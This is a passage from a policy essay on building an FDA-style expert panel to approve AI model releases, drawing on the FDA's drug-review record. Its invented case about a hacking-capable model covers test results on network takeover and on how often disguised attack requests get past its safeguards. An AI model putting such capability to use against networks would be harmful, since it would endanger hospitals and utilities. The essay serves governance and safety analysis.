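Many of the people a model could harm will never use it. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the organisations that use an AI system from the people they use it on, and the victims of a cyberattack are a third group. The FDA's opioid reviews are a useful precedent, though partly as a warning, since the Zohydro panel seems to have split over what "safe" meant. Whoever asks a panel whether an AI model is safe should specify whose safety they mean, and the panel should include people who can speak for those at risk, such as hospital network managers.

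Whether a model can be recalled depends on how the developer releases it. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. That is easier than recalling a drug from pharmacies. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host harmful models to take them down, which would slow their spread but not remove the copies people already have.

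The FDA's practice of approving a drug early and checking it later could suit a model that stays on a company's servers, but not one with published weights, which cannot be recalled. A panel should demand much stronger evidence before approving an irreversible release. Thieves could copy the weights before any release, so security needs its own review during training.

### Seven design choices

The FDA's record supports some features of a possible AI panel better than others.

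| Design choice | Evidence from the FDA | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote simultaneously | Fewer unanimous votes after 2007, but other rules changed too | Moderate for more independent votes, weak for better decisions |
| Separate questions on facts and acceptable risk | Synercid, Relyvrio and RP1 | Clear reasoning, but no controlled test |
| Regulator publishes reasons for overrides | Zohydro, aducanumab and a survey of members | Weak for better decisions |
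| Members disclose financial ties | Studies of votes, with mixed results | Moderate that some ties go with favourable votes, weak that disclosure helps |
| Officials cannot pick members to suit a decision | The peptide votes | Strong that selection can decide a vote, weak on how to prevent it |
| No release without approval | Thalidomide | Strong that it gives a regulator leverage, disputed whether it is worth the delay |
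| Review continues after release | Vioxx, Avandia and late confirmatory trials | Strong that approval misses some harms |

Simultaneous voting is easy to adopt, so a panel should use it even if the evidence for it is only moderate, while keeping plenty of time for questions. Members could also cast a private practice vote before the discussion, and comparing it with the final vote would show how often the discussion changed their minds.

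When a regulator overrides its panel, it should publish its reasons before the release, while members can still reply. The aducanumab panel did not have that chance. If the regulator relies on important new evidence, it should take that evidence back to the panel.

Members of an AI panel should disclose shares, consulting work and research support, including free computing power. The FDA studies give little reason to exclude everyone with a financial tie, and experts are scarcer in AI than in medicine. A reasonable compromise would bar employees and shareholders of the developer and its direct rivals from voting on the developer's model, but let them answer questions.

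An independent body could appoint a large pool of members for fixed terms and draw each panel from it by lot. The regulator would then have less chance to choose voters after learning which model they would review. The FDA has not tried this, so its record is evidence that the selection of members needs some protection, but not that this method would work.

If models can't be released without approval, the regulator also needs a deadline, or it could block a model by doing nothing. If it missed the deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, but the model would stay unreleased. Under the 1938 law, by contrast, a drug could go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline.

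Approval could also expire after six months unless the developer supplied data on how people had used the model. A developer that delayed its evidence, as some drug companies did with confirmatory trials, would lose sales. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also require developers to report near misses, which could reveal a weakness before it caused serious harm.

### A hypothetical panel on a model that can hack

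The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to sell a new model, H, to all its customers. The model would run on the developer's own servers. The panel has eleven members: five computer security specialists, three experts in testing AI, a statistician, and network managers from a hospital and a water company. They receive four pieces of evidence:

- With its safeguards off, H took control of 22 of 40 simulated company networks without human help. The developer's previous model managed 6.
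- Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so H would probably do worse against a well-run company.
- Testers sent 10,000 disguised requests for help with an attack, and the safeguards blocked 9,940 of them (99.4%).
- Fifty organisations that tried H for a month used it to find and fix 300 serious flaws in their own software.

The statistician points out that if safeguards block 99.4% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.994^100). Real attackers might do better, because they learn from failures, or worse, because the developer can close their accounts.

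The members vote simultaneously on three questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| With its safeguards off, can H break into a typical mid-sized company's network without expert help? | 9 | 2 |
| Does the evidence show that the safeguards would stop most determined attackers for the first six months? | 4 | 7 |
| Do the expected benefits of releasing H to all customers outweigh the expected harms, including harm to people who do not use it? | 5 | 6 |

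Two of the questions are about facts, and the last is about acceptable risk. At least one member doubted the safeguards but still favoured release, perhaps because defenders would gain more from H than attackers would.

In their explanations, four of the six opponents say they would let hospitals, utilities and software companies use H first. If the five supporters would also accept this, nine of the eleven members favour some kind of release, which the 6–5 vote against general release doesn't show. The regulator refuses the general release but allows the limited one for 60 days. The panel will then use records of how H was used to vote again on the safeguards and the general release.

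Each member also writes down the probability that a general release of H would contribute to a serious attack within six months. Over many reviews, the regulator could compare these forecasts with events and learn whose judgement to trust. It could not score forecasts about models that were never released. Studies of the FDA have the same limitation.

### Delay, capture, secrecy and false reassurance

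Delays in approval can cause real losses. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A ten-month review would take most of that time, while a 30-day review would take 7–10% of it.

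A regulator could reduce the harm from delay further by reviewing only the most capable models and giving defenders early access, which the essay calls reasonable. *Certified Safe* warns that a threshold based on computing power might not separate safe models from dangerous ones. Some delay would remain, and the essay is right that any judgement about safety should count the benefits people lose by waiting. The third question in the hypothetical asks members to count these benefits.

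Critics also fear that large companies would capture the regulator, an objection David Sacks raised to Amodei's plan. Exempting small developers would only partly address this. The AI Now Institute has a related concern about funding, citing a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, under terms the agency negotiates with the industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute still recommends compulsory fees, because an underfunded regulator would depend on companies for help. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests a sensible division in which companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund the people who define "safe". Politicians could still fill a panel with allies under that division, so protecting how members are selected would still matter.

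Secrecy is a harder problem for AI models than for drugs, because a public hearing on how a model breaks into networks could teach people to do it. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. Committee members with security clearance could examine the attack methods in private, then publish the questions, the votes, their financial ties and a summary of the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists notes that federally funded research centres already have suitable secure facilities. Outsiders still could not check the central facts, just as they could not when the FDA relied on confidential trial data to approve selinexor. But members could usually explain publicly how much risk they would accept without revealing how an attack works.

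Of the objections to expert approval, false reassurance is the hardest to address with better procedure. Customers might treat a favourable vote as proof that a model is safe, even though the panel examined only one version for a few dangers. The regulator could reduce this risk by stating which version, tools and customers its approval covers. Even so, a mistaken approval could do more damage in AI than in medicine. Doctors and insurers can refuse a drug they doubt, as many did with aducanumab, but the AI Now Institute finds no comparable safeguard for AI.

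Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. If nobody could enforce a panel's "no" votes, the panel might even make matters worse, because developers could advertise the favourable votes and ignore the others.
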